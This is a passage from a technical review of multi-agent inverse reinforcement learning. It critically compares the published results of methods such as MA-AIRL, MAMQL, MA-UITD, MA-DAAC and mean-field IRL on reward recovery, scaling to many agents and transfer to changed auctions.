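Yu and colleagues first describe comparing rewards for the same states and actions, then comparing returns for whole trajectories. Potential shaping largely cancels over a trajectory, so their correlations may look better than those of later studies that compare rewards step by step.

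MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL differ less clearly in their returns. In the communication task, their Pearson correlations were very different, but both came within 1% of the experts' return of −12.7, while random play scored −125.8. In the navigation task, the experts scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8.

In keep-away, Yu and colleagues paired each learned policy with an expert opponent. The MA-AIRL agent scored −6.79 against the expert adversary, about the same as the expert agent's −6.80. The expert agent scored −7.37 against the MA-AIRL adversary, so the learned adversary blocked slightly better than the expert one. The same experts had supplied the demonstrations, so these opponents were not new.

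### MAMQL on gems, soup and a junction

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in 2025 on three games that mix cooperation and competition to different degrees:

- In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 each. Purple gems pay 6, but only when both agents stand on purple gems at the same time.
- In Overcooked, two cooks each receive 10 whenever either of them delivers a soup.
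- In Highway, four cars cross a junction. Each gets 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision.

The researchers compared MAMQL with MA-AIRL, a copied policy, and a multi-agent version of IQ-Learn, whose critic takes all agents' actions as input. The table gives average returns, which are per agent for Gems.

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
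| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Multi-agent IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Copied policy | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in Gems and Highway but earned little more than half their return in Overcooked. In Gems, it picked up red and blue gems on the way to purple ones, while multi-agent IQ-Learn pursued only the purple ones.

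Haynam and colleagues mention that the driving simulator can handle different numbers of cars, but all their Highway results are for four. They did not infer the reward again with a different number of cars or reuse the four-car reward with one, so the experiment does not test transfer to larger or smaller groups.

On training trajectories, the average squared difference between true and inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times lower for MAMQL than for the baselines. Unlike a correlation, this error can increase with a harmless change of scale or an added constant. It can also be low for a poor estimate when most true rewards are zero. A game of Overcooked lasts 50 steps and includes only a few deliveries, so an inferred reward of zero everywhere would be right on almost every step.

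In Gems, Haynam and colleagues gave the experts an extra reward for approaching purple gems, to make the experts easier to train. Unless this was pure potential shaping, the experts pursued a slightly different goal from the one used to score the inferred rewards.

### Good imitation with an unrelated reward

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with both earlier methods in October 2026. In Simple Spread, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep a "good" agent away from its target. Zhang and colleagues' version of Gems ends once the agents have collected a purple gem together, so its returns aren't comparable with those of Haynam and colleagues. The table shows results for discrete actions, averaged over three training runs, with correlations calculated on steps from 500 episodes the algorithms had not seen.

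| Game and score | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, return | −21.592 | −22.135 | −28.098 | −21.848 |
| Simple Spread, Pearson | | 0.641 | −0.140 | 0.940 |
| Simple Push adversary, return | 0.722 | −0.041 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Simple Push adversary, Pearson | | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.564 |
| Simple Push good agent, return | −7.228 | −7.885 | −7.443 | −7.319 |
| Simple Push good agent, Pearson | | 0.581 | −0.003 | 0.854 |
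| Gems, return | 3.581 | 0.516 | 2.587 | 2.953 |
| Gems, Pearson | | 0.230 | 0.142 | 0.711 |

MA-UITD came first on every measure in the table, but the results for MAMQL and MA-AIRL show that returns are a poor guide to whether an algorithm has found the reward. In Simple Push and Gems, MAMQL imitated the experts better than MA-AIRL did, yet its rewards had almost no linear relation to the true ones. For the good agent in Simple Push, MA-AIRL had the lowest return but a reward correlation of 0.581, while MAMQL's correlation was about zero.

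MAMQL's rewards may be better than these correlations suggest, because they could be shaped versions of the true rewards. MA-UITD assumes that reward depends only on the state an agent reaches, which excludes most potential shaping and suits these games. In Simple Spread, its reward network also receives only the distances between the agents and landmarks and between the two agents, which make up most of what the true reward depends on. Zhang and colleagues gave all the methods the same information about states and actions, but only MA-UITD restricts reward to the state reached. They did not train new agents on MAMQL's rewards, which would have shown whether those rewards were shaped or wrong.

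Half of the Gems demonstrations came from cooperative experts and half from competitive ones, so the demonstrations mixed two conventions. MA-AIRL's theory assumes a single equilibrium, and its agents collected no purple gems. Purple gems made up 50% of the gems collected in the demonstrations, 51% of those collected by MAMQL agents, and 45% of those collected by MA-UITD agents.

The returns for Simple Push come from what Zhang and colleagues call "cross-play", which evaluates one learned policy at a time, apparently against an expert opponent. The policy is used as trained, so it still reflects expectations about the old opponent's behaviour. Cross-play therefore doesn't test whether an agent could optimise the inferred reward against a new opponent.

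Zhang and colleagues also ran MA-UITD with continuous actions, where they report no results for other methods:

| Game and agent | Pearson | Spearman | Expert return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.828 | 0.388 | −33.338 | −36.783 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.339 | 0.322 | −0.063 | −2.286 |
| Simple Push, good agent | 0.717 | 0.396 | −6.707 | −8.611 |
| Gems, red | 0.663 | 0.294 | 3.337 (mean of both) | 3.983 (mean of both) |
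| Gems, blue | 0.643 | 0.305 | | |

The adversary's reward was the hardest to recover with discrete actions too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Spearman values are low because many steps have similar rewards, so small errors change their order. The return in Gems is higher than the experts' 3.337, although they describe the two as matching. Perfect imitation would have given the same return as the experts, so the learned agents must have departed from the demonstrated mixture of cooperation and competition.

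### Different weights, almost the same behaviour

An analyst who knows the form of the reward can compare the inferred weights directly with the true ones. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) does this for two agents moving along a line. Agent 2 receives a reward for being near agent 1, and agent 1 receives a reward when agent 2 is near a certain goal, so agent 1 goes to the goal and agent 2 follows. Both also receive penalties for speed and acceleration, which makes six weights in total.

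The GS-CIOC algorithm approximates the rewards around each recorded trajectory with quadratic functions and searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. When all the true rewards were quadratic, it estimated the weight on agent 2's position in agent 1's reward at 23.9, close to the true value of 25. When the reward term attracting agent 2 to agent 1 was not quadratic, that estimate was 34.3, and the estimated weight on agent 2's speed was 13.0 instead of 10.

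Neumeyer and colleagues then solved the same game again with the inferred rewards and calculated the average log-likelihood of a set of test actions under the resulting policies. Summed over the two agents, it was −3.37, compared with −3.36 for the true rewards. This is a stricter test than scoring a policy left over from training, but errors of 30% or more in two weights still had almost no effect on behaviour. These errors could matter in a new game where agent 1 has to weigh guiding its partner against some other goal.

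A one-agent version of the algorithm assigned a weight of 0 to agent 1's interest in agent 2's position. This version treats agent 2 as a moving obstacle that follows its recorded path whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can gain nothing by trying to influence it. IESAR also uses one-agent IRL, but it avoids this error because the estimated partner in the induced problem responds to changes in the state.

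In a separate test, two agents crossed paths and only had to avoid each other. The true weight on being close was −8 for each agent. With all other weights fixed at their true values, GS-CIOC estimated −7.1 and −7.3, and the one-agent version estimated −6.1 and −6.3. Ignoring the other agent's reactions causes much smaller errors when neither agent is trying to steer the other.

### IESAR on Keep-Away

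Fu and colleagues chose regret as their main score for IESAR because they saw no obvious way to measure the distance between two rewards in a continuous game. In their version of Keep-Away, player 1 tries to get close to a landmark and player 2 tries to push player 1 away. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Regret | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
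| Copied policy | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| IESAR | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
| Random | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

All three learning methods had far lower regret than random play, so Fu and colleagues' description of them as "roughly equivalent" is fair by that measure. But IESAR's player 1 earned 2.66 less than the expert, while the copied policy earned only 0.03 less. IESAR's results also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.90 for player 1's return.

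In an exactly zero-sum game, a regret of 0.067 would keep player 1's return within 0.067 of its equilibrium value, so these numbers would be hard to reconcile. Keep-Away isn't quite zero-sum, because player 2 also gets a reward for being near the landmark, so IESAR may have found a different near-equilibrium that is worse for player 1. Alternatively, the optimiser used to estimate regret may have missed better policies, a weakness of the score that Fu and colleagues acknowledge. In either case, the low regret doesn't show that IESAR reproduced the demonstrated play.

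### Inferring how much agents value others

In *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) tested their model of altruism in simulations. They call the weight λᵢ that an agent gives to its partners' rewards the agent's "fairness", although λᵢ doesn't measure a preference for equal shares. Their best method first samples policies that could have produced the recordings. It then samples rewards and values of λᵢ, favouring those under which the policies are close to a quantal response equilibrium.

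The first simulations used random two-player games with five states and three actions. Only one of the six tested combinations of model and sampling method consistently separated λᵢ from the intrinsic reward.

They then used this combination in a cooking game with 390 states, where delivering a soup is worth 1 to the cook who delivers it. The three cooks had λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1. In one condition the algorithm received trajectories from all three possible pairs of cooks, and in the other from only one pair. Each condition had 3,072 trajectories in total. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1, except in the middle column, which adds up errors over pairs of agents.

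| Cooks observed | Error in λ | Error in differences between λ values | Error in intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, always together | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three, in all pairs | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The estimates of λ from a single pair were worse than guessing, despite the large amount of data. Observing each cook with two partners cut the errors by more than half, which is consistent with the proofs that one group is not enough. An error of 0.46 is still large for the only quantity that distinguishes selfish cooks from altruistic ones.

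The simulation also favoured the method. All the cooks had the same intrinsic reward and the algorithm used this fact, so every recording helped to determine that reward. The cooks' behaviour followed the assumed equilibrium model exactly, apart from an unknown noise level. People who cook together may want different things, and then the algorithm would have to infer a separate intrinsic reward for each person. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not test whether their estimates predict how a new pair would behave.

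### Why high scores don't establish transfer

Testing on recordings the algorithm hasn't seen, the usual guard against overfitting, isn't enough to test transfer in these games. Zhang and colleagues' 500 test episodes came from the same experts as the training data, so the agents faced the same partners and visited nearly the same states.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which infers rewards for many related tasks, uses a more demanding evaluation. It calculates separate correlations for states that a task visits and states that it doesn't. It also optimises the inferred rewards under altered dynamics and compares the resulting return with the best possible return. A similar test for games would use partners whose policies differ from those in the demonstrations.

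The choice of partner can matter a great deal. In Chicken, the correlation between player 1's true payoffs and the rewards that IESAR inferred is 1 if player 2 goes straight, as in the demonstrations, but −1 if player 2 swerves.

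## Evidence on scaling to many agents

None of the simulations in the previous section put more than four agents in a game, whereas a city has thousands of drivers. Adding agents makes inference more expensive in four ways:

- The joint action space grows exponentially. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and an unrestricted reward function has a separate value for each of them in every state.
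- Some algorithms have to work out how all the agents would behave under each candidate reward, so they solve a whole game at every step of the learning loop.
- A reward function with more inputs usually takes more demonstrations to pin down.
- Algorithms that learn by trial and error need more runs in a simulator, because each agent has to learn while all the others keep changing.

A method can reduce one of these requirements without reducing the others. IESAR, for example, avoids solving the game by treating each agent's decisions as a separate single-agent problem, but it still needs enough demonstrations to estimate every agent's policy.

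### What makes the problem hard in theory

Checking that observed behaviour is an equilibrium can be much easier than finding one. If an observer knows the policies and can list all the payoffs, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the rewards, as in the early methods. This approach becomes difficult with many agents because the list of payoffs gets so long.

Freihaut and Ramponi cite results by Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) on *succinct games*, in which a short description determines every payoff. One example is a road network where each driver's travel time depends only on how many others use the same roads. Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that the players are in a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one action in advance instead of following a shared signal. Their algorithms infer the payoffs in polynomial time if the observer knows the game's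 structure, so the computation stays manageable as the description gets longer. Without that knowledge, the problem is NP-hard, and probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. Typical cases may be easier, but an analyst studying many agents will probably have to supply some structure, such as who affects whom.

Perfectly rational players can also make the problem harder. In *Stackelberg games*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. According to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), similar inverse problems are intractable under perfect rationality, but bounded rationality makes efficient learning provably possible. This result fits the earlier finding that noisy choices carry information about the size of payoffs, but it doesn't help with the difficulty of scaling to many players.

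For the amount of data, Freihaut and Ramponi prove an upper bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples that is enough to recover the feasible reward set from a Nash equilibrium is of order

γ² · R_max² · S · |A₁| · |A₂| · … · |Aₙ| / [(1 − γ)⁴ · ε²]

Here S is the number of states, R_max the largest possible reward, |Aᵢ| the number of actions of agent i, and ε the regret that the observer will tolerate. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and the full formula gives about 2 million samples for them with ten states, γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and ε = 1. For ten such agents, it gives about 790 billion. Their bound for two noisy players is also multiplied by the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability makes the bound 16 times larger.

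The upper bound shows that this many samples are enough, but fewer might also be enough. It applies to games without any structure and assumes an observer who can request a sample of any joint action in any state. The algorithm samples every joint action in every state equally often, including ones the agents would never take.

Assuming some structure in the payoffs can greatly reduce how many must be learned. Suppose an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the other nine agents choose each of the five actions. There are 715 possible combinations of these counts, so each state has 5 × 715 = 3,575 payoffs to learn instead of 9.8 million. Restrictions of this kind also reduced the number of rival policies in Liu and Lin's proofs.

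### Sixteen agents with separate rewards

*Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) reported the first direct test of how adversarial methods such as MA-AIRL perform as the number of agents grows. It introduced MA-DAAC, which keeps MA-AIRL's discriminators but changes how the policies learn.

The baselines, MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL, train a separate critic for each agent, and every critic takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. MA-DAAC shares most of the critic among the agents and uses *attention* to condense the input. To estimate agent i's return, it does the following:

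1. It encodes each agent's observation and action as a vector eⱼ.
2. It gives every other agent j a weight proportional to exp((W_K eⱼ) · (W_Q eᵢ)), where W_K and W_Q are learned matrices that all agents share. The weights add up to one.
3. It adds up the other agents' features using these weights, and combines the sum with agent i's own features.

The sum has the same length whether there are two other agents or fifteen, and the critic can learn to focus on the few that matter. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of agents. Jeon and colleagues describe the baselines' growth as exponential, though separate critics whose inputs lengthen with each added agent would suggest growth closer to quadratic.

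MA-DAAC also reuses old simulator runs for training, while the baselines learn only from their latest runs. Because the methods differ in both attention and the reuse of old runs, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from attention.

Keep Away and Cooperative Communication had two agents each, and Cooperative Navigation had three. The larger task, Rover Tower, had 8, 12 or 16. Half the agents in Rover Tower are mobile rovers and half are stationary towers. Each tower has a destination and must guide a randomly assigned rover there by sending it messages. The algorithms received 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations of 25 steps each, then trained for 50,000 simulated episodes in the small tasks and 100,000 in Rover Tower. In Rover Tower, they therefore took at least 500 simulated steps for every demonstrated step.

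In the small tasks, all three methods eventually imitated the experts about equally well, but MA-DAAC needed fewer episodes. In Rover Tower with 16 agents, MA-DAAC's lead was larger with fewer demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, MA-DAAC's policies scored 82.2, MA-AIRL's 47.5 and MA-GAIL's 41.0. With 200, MA-DAAC's scored 113.1, MA-AIRL's 108.5 and MA-GAIL's 104.9. The experts scored 123.9.

Jeon and colleagues then trained new policies using only the finished rewards, a check that many later studies skipped. They trained for another 100,000 episodes in Rover Tower and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for every method's rewards, so the differences in the next table come from the rewards. Random agents scored between −7 and −8.4.

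| Agents | Demonstrations | Experts | New agents, MA-GAIL reward | New agents, MA-AIRL reward | New agents, MA-DAAC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 127.5 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 102.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 127.5 | 44.8 | 92.7 | 108.9 |
| 12 | 50 | 126.3 | 45.2 | 66.7 | 86.1 |
| 12 | 200 | 126.3 | 72.7 | 98.0 | 117.6 |
| 16 | 50 | 123.9 | 21.0 | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| 16 | 200 | 123.9 | 58.0 | 84.5 | 106.9 |

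With 16 agents and 200 demonstrations, MA-DAAC's rewards took new agents 87% of the way from random to expert play, compared with 70% for MA-AIRL's and 50% for MA-GAIL's. Jeon and colleagues write that retrained agents score lower as the number of agents rises. This holds with 50 demonstrations, but with 200, MA-DAAC's rewards worked better for 12 agents than for 8, and about as well for 16. Within this range, having too few demonstrations seems to lower scores more than adding agents does.

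The new agents usually did worse in Rover Tower than the policies that had learned alongside the rewards. With 8 agents and 200 demonstrations, the score fell from 129.9 to 108.9 for MA-DAAC and from 129.9 to 44.8 for MA-GAIL. The large drop for MA-GAIL fits the earlier point that its final discriminators make poor rewards. In Cooperative Navigation, new agents trained on MA-DAAC's rewards outscored the experts (−69.5 versus −77.1), perhaps because the experts had not fully learned the task.

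The Rover Tower scores above all come from rewards that depend only on an agent's own observation and action. Jeon and colleagues also tried centralised discriminators, whose rewards depend on every agent's observations. With 16 agents and 200 demonstrations, new agents trained on those rewards scored 2.7 for MA-DAAC, −21.4 for MA-AIRL and −38.1 for MA-GAIL, which is close to random play or worse. Jeon and colleagues attribute the low scores to the larger input, which the same demonstrations cover more thinly. This matters for transfer because the rewards that scaled well can reflect the other agents only as far as each agent observes them.

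They also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, but could not reproduce the high correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported for MA-AIRL, possibly because of differences in implementation. They found that agents could reach expert scores by optimising rewards that correlate only weakly with the true ones. The retraining test therefore shows that the inferred rewards lead to good behaviour in the original game with the original number of agents, but they could still differ from the true rewards in ways that this game doesn't reveal.

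*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper, tested slightly more agents but didn't check the inferred reward more thoroughly. It builds symmetries into MA-AIRL, such as the fact that rotating a whole scene shouldn't change how good it is. It reports returns for 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents in Rendezvous, a task where the agents have to meet. To examine the reward, the paper plots it for one randomly chosen agent in one state. The agent was towards the right of the group, and the inferred reward sensibly favoured accelerating to the left, while the reward from plain MA-AIRL favoured the right.

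Researchers appear to have systematically tested the inferred rewards, and not only the policies, for no more than sixteen agents with separate rewards. Those sixteen agents had only two roles between them.

### Replacing the other agents with a distribution

If all the agents have the same reward and are interchangeable, the observer doesn't need to track each one. When each of a hundred agents can be in any of ten states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, but ten numbers are enough to describe the share of agents in each state. This distribution over states is the *mean field*, μ.

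An agent's reward then has the form r(s, a, μ), with its own state and action and the mean field as inputs. In a *mean-field equilibrium*, two conditions hold. The shared policy π is a best response to the mean field, and the mean field is the one that results when everybody follows π:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ)

The sum runs over states s and actions a, and P gives the probability of the next state.

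Mean-field IRL uses recordings to separate these two conditions:

1. Estimate μₜ(s) as the share of recorded trajectories that are in state s at time t.
2. Hold this estimate fixed, so that the population becomes part of the environment.
3. Look for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is a good response for one agent.

The algorithm never has to solve the game. It uses the same idea as the induced Markov decision process, but with one problem for the whole population instead of one for each agent.

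An earlier approach treated the population as one decision-maker that maximises its average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works only if the agents cooperate fully. For example, drivers might choose between a main road, which always takes 60 minutes, and a shortcut, which takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Self-interested drivers all take the shortcut because it is never slower. A planner would send half of them each way and cut the average trip to 45 minutes. An observer who sees everyone on the shortcut and believes a planner sent them there will wrongly infer that each driver likes it enough to outweigh 60 minutes of travel.

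Chen and colleagues' own method, MFIRL, infers the reward of an individual. It searches for the reward that maximises

(average return of the demonstrations) − (highest return that any policy can get against the estimated mean field)

In theory, this difference is at most zero, and it equals zero if the demonstrated policy is optimal. Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the true reward is among the solutions. But a reward of zero everywhere also makes the difference zero, so the theorem doesn't show that the method will find the true reward. Chen and colleagues say they want any reward that explains the demonstrations.

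### Tests with a hundred interchangeable agents

Chen and colleagues tested MFIRL on five models with 100 agents each, including companies that invest in product quality and computers that spread malware. Each agent's problem was tiny, though, with at most ten states and three actions. A large population helps with data, because one run of the game supplies 100 trajectories for inferring a single shared reward, while the same run gives the population-level method only one sample. With the original dynamics, MFIRL came close to the experts in the three non-cooperative models, but the population-level method did not.

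They then changed the dynamics. In the investment model, for example, investing becomes half as effective once average quality passes a threshold, which they raised from 4 to 5. They recomputed the policy that maximises the population's average reward under both the true and the inferred reward, and summed the statistical distance (KL divergence) between the two policies over all states and steps. The total was 0.305 for MFIRL and 1.130 for the population-level method in the investment model, and 0.411 and 1.466 in the malware model. The returns were much closer. In the investment model, they were −35.5 for MFIRL and −35.9 for the population-level method, compared with −35.1 for the true reward.

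Chen and colleagues chose this cooperative optimum because it is more likely to be unique than an equilibrium, so the test doesn't show whether the inferred reward predicts what self-interested agents would do under the new dynamics.

Another experiment simulated battles between two groups of 64 agents on a grid. The penalty for attacking was larger when an agent's comrades were far away, so the reward depended on the mean field. MFIRL again came closer to the experts than the population-level method did. Although there were 128 agents in total, they formed only two groups, and the agents within each group were interchangeable.

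The related method MF-AIRL allows for imperfect agents. In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add a bonus for randomness to each agent's return and infer the reward with a discriminator like the one in MA-AIRL. The potential-shaping term can depend on the mean field as well as the state. The equilibrium is unique if the bonus is large relative to the rewards, so uniqueness trades off against strategic behaviour, as in Chicken.

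The next table gives the distance between policies in MF-AIRL's test under changed dynamics, where lower is better. The totals are comparable only within a row.

| Model | MF-AIRL | MFIRL | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus infection | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

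MF-AIRL performed best in every model, though the differences are small in the last three. The test is easier than a real forecast because a forecaster wouldn't know the new mean field. Chen and colleagues used the true reward to compute the new equilibrium, then asked how one agent with the inferred reward would respond to that population. If everyone acted on a slightly wrong reward, the mean field would shift and the errors could build up.

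In a separate comparison, with the original dynamics and very little randomness, the MF-AIRL paper lists a policy distance and a variance for MF-AIRL in each of the five models. After rounding, all ten numbers equal those that the MFIRL paper lists for MFIRL under changed dynamics. Two methods in different experiments should not match this exactly, so at least one of the tables probably contains misplaced results. The MFIRL distances of 0.305 and 0.411 are among the numbers in doubt.

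### A good policy and an undetermined reward

Two more recent mean-field methods handle a wider range of rewards and settings, but neither was tested with larger numbers of distinct agents. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features fixed in advance. Its method builds the reward from weighted similarities to reference situations, measured by a function called a *kernel*. In a traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on their state, the error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth of that from a linear reward with about as many parameters. The theory assumes that the observer knows the mean field exactly, and Anahtarci and colleagues leave the effect of finite data to future work.

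Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, cover agents that maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. They also take the mean field as known. One of their examples is a malware model, in which each computer has a severity x between 0 and 0.9 and its owner can either do nothing or pay for a repair that resets x to 0. The true reward is

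r = −0.1x − x · m − 0.4 (if the owner repairs)

where m is the average severity in the population. The recovered policy is close to the experts' policy. Its largest error is at x = 0.5, where the experts always repair and the recovered policy does so 86.4% of the time.

Alkır and colleagues compare policies, not rewards, and in this example the demonstrations can't determine the reward. The population is in a steady state, so m is always 0.317. The terms −0.1x and −x · m are both fixed multiples of x, and only their sum, about −0.417x, affects behaviour. A reward of −0.417x that does not depend on the other computers fits the data equally well.

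The two rewards would lead to different predictions if repairs became cheaper. More owners would repair, and m might fall to, say, 0.1. The true cost of severity would then drop to 0.2 per unit, so owners would have less reason to repair, while the reward without interaction would keep the cost at 0.417 and predict too many repairs. To tell the two rewards apart, the observer would have to see populations with different average severities, just as an observer of two players needs to see different rivals. A population that is still changing supplies some of this variation, so the 50-step games that Chen and colleagues used have an advantage over a steady state.

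### What interchangeable agents leave out

Treating agents as interchangeable gives all of them the same reward. If half the drivers in a city care only about time and half only about tolls, the inferred reward will describe a driver who cares about both, who may not exist. Chen and colleagues suggest recording each agent's type as part of its state. This works if the observer can tell the types apart and has demonstrations from each. Giving every agent its own type, however, eliminates the saving in data.

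Other methods take an intermediate approach. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) adds a hidden variable to MF-AIRL to handle demonstrations from different tasks. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* pools data from agents whose rewards are mixtures of a few shared components.

The mean field also leaves out relationships between particular agents. It includes how many computers are infected but not which ones exchange files. In the limit of a very large population, no single agent can influence the mean field, so the model cannot represent a shop that cuts its prices because one particular competitor did, or a driver who gives way to a friend. These effects may be negligible among thousands of drivers, but they can decide the outcome when five airlines compete on a route.

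A practical advantage of a mean-field reward is that its inputs stay the same when the number of agents changes, so an analyst can infer r(s, a, μ) from 100 agents and apply it to 1,000 without redefining anything. But μ gives the share of agents in each state, not how many there are, so the reward treats 50 cars out of 100 on a road the same as 500 out of 1,000. That is reasonable if the road in the larger city is ten times as wide, but if the road is the same width, the reward needs to depend on the number of cars. An analyst can't tell from recordings of a single city which kind of reward is right.

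## Experiments that reuse inferred rewards in changed interactions

The most direct test of transfer is to infer a reward from one interaction, change the interaction, and have an agent optimise the same reward. Fu and colleagues did this in 2021 with a simulated auction in which a bidder faced weaker rivals. Several later experiments kept the players the same and changed something else, such as the environment or how fast the agents learn.

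### Weaker rivals in an auction

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who bids what the item is worth to her gains nothing by winning, so she bids less, by an amount that depends on her rivals. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to her, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If she bids just over 6, she always wins and gains about 4. If she bids just over 4, she gains about 6 when she wins, but she wins only half the time, so her average gain is about 3. She should therefore bid just over 6.

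Now suppose the rivals' highest bid drops to 2 or 4. By the same reasoning, her best bid is just over 4. The painting is still worth 10 to her, but if she repeated her old bid, she would overpay by 2.

Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders whose valuations varied from auction to auction around means of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The bidders trained against their rivals' past play until their strategies settled. The inference algorithm received only the bids. Because a higher valuation always led to a higher bid, the algorithm could estimate the valuation behind each bid by inverting the estimated bidding strategy.

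The first experiment tested whether this recovers the mean valuations in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots. In a generalised second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the best slot and pays the second-highest bid, the next bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. The estimated means were close to the true ones in all three formats.

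For the transfer test, they kept the first-price format and left the first bidder unchanged, with a mean valuation of 1.0. They lowered the other three means by 1, to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.0. They then compared four ways for the first bidder to play:

- The *oracle* knows its true reward and plays the equilibrium of each auction.
- The *copied policy* keeps the strategy from the first auction, and the rivals adjust to it.
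- The *neural-network reward* is a flexible function inferred from the first auction. The bidder optimises it again in the new auction until everyone reaches an equilibrium.
- The *one-parameter valuation* works the same way, but the reward is the auction's own payoff formula with a single unknown, the mean valuation.

| First bidder | Payoff, old rivals | Payoff, new rivals | Share of oracle, old rivals | Share of oracle, new rivals |
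|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.257 | 0.464 | 100% | 100% |
| Copied policy | 0.208 | 0.386 | 81% | 83% |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 | 87% | 79% |
| One-parameter valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 | 98% | 99% |

Every payoff rose because the rivals were weaker, so the shares of the oracle's payoff are more informative than the raw payoffs. By that measure, the one-parameter valuation did almost as well as before, while the neural-network reward did worse and ended up no better than copying. Fu and colleagues think the network learned a function that fit play at the old equilibrium but didn't represent the auction's payoffs elsewhere, as happened in Chicken.

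The result for the copied policy is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues describe this policy as the oracle's own strategy from the first auction, so it should have matched the oracle there, but it earned only 81% as much. It did no worse relative to the oracle after the rivals changed, so most of its shortfall seems to come from something other than that change, such as copying errors or chance.

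The table's caption gives 10 random seeds, meaning repetitions with different random numbers, but the text gives 5. The copied policy's payoff against the new rivals had a standard deviation of 0.117 between runs. The valuation's lead over the copied policy is about 1.9 standard errors with 10 runs and 1.4 with 5, so it could be due to chance. The valuation's lead over the neural-network reward is more than 4 standard errors in either case.

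The simulated auction also differed from an ordinary first-price auction. Fu and colleagues wanted payoffs that change smoothly with the bids, so they drew the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(bid). The winner paid the highest bid, even if someone else had made it. This may explain why they write that weaker rivals call for higher bids, the opposite of the painting example. Suppose the first bidder's valuation is 1 and her three rivals each bid 1.5. She would lose at least 0.5 by winning, so she should bid as low as possible. If the rivals each bid 0.5 instead, she would gain 0.5 by winning, and she could raise her bid to 0.5 to make winning more likely without raising the price. The experiment shows transfer in an auction with unusual incentives, and the size of the effect could differ under the ordinary rule.

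### A reward with the rules built in

The one-parameter reward transferred well partly because the researchers supplied nearly all of it:

reward = (valuation − price) × probability of winning

The formula gives a payoff for any combination of bids, including ones that nobody made in the first auction, and the algorithm had to infer only one number. Fu and colleagues restricted the reward class to achieve player-agnostic rationality. The restriction was correct because the simulated bidders did follow this formula.

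A correctly inferred valuation should still predict a bidder's behavior after much larger changes than a switch to weaker rivals. Suppose an ordinary first-price auction has n bidders, whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids (n − 1)/n of her valuation. Someone who values a painting at 60 bids 30 against one rival and 45 against three, and in a second-price auction she bids 60. An analyst who sees the bid of 30 can infer the valuation of 60 and predict both of the other bids. Fu and colleagues inferred valuations in three auction formats, but they didn't use valuations from one format in another or test a different number of bidders.

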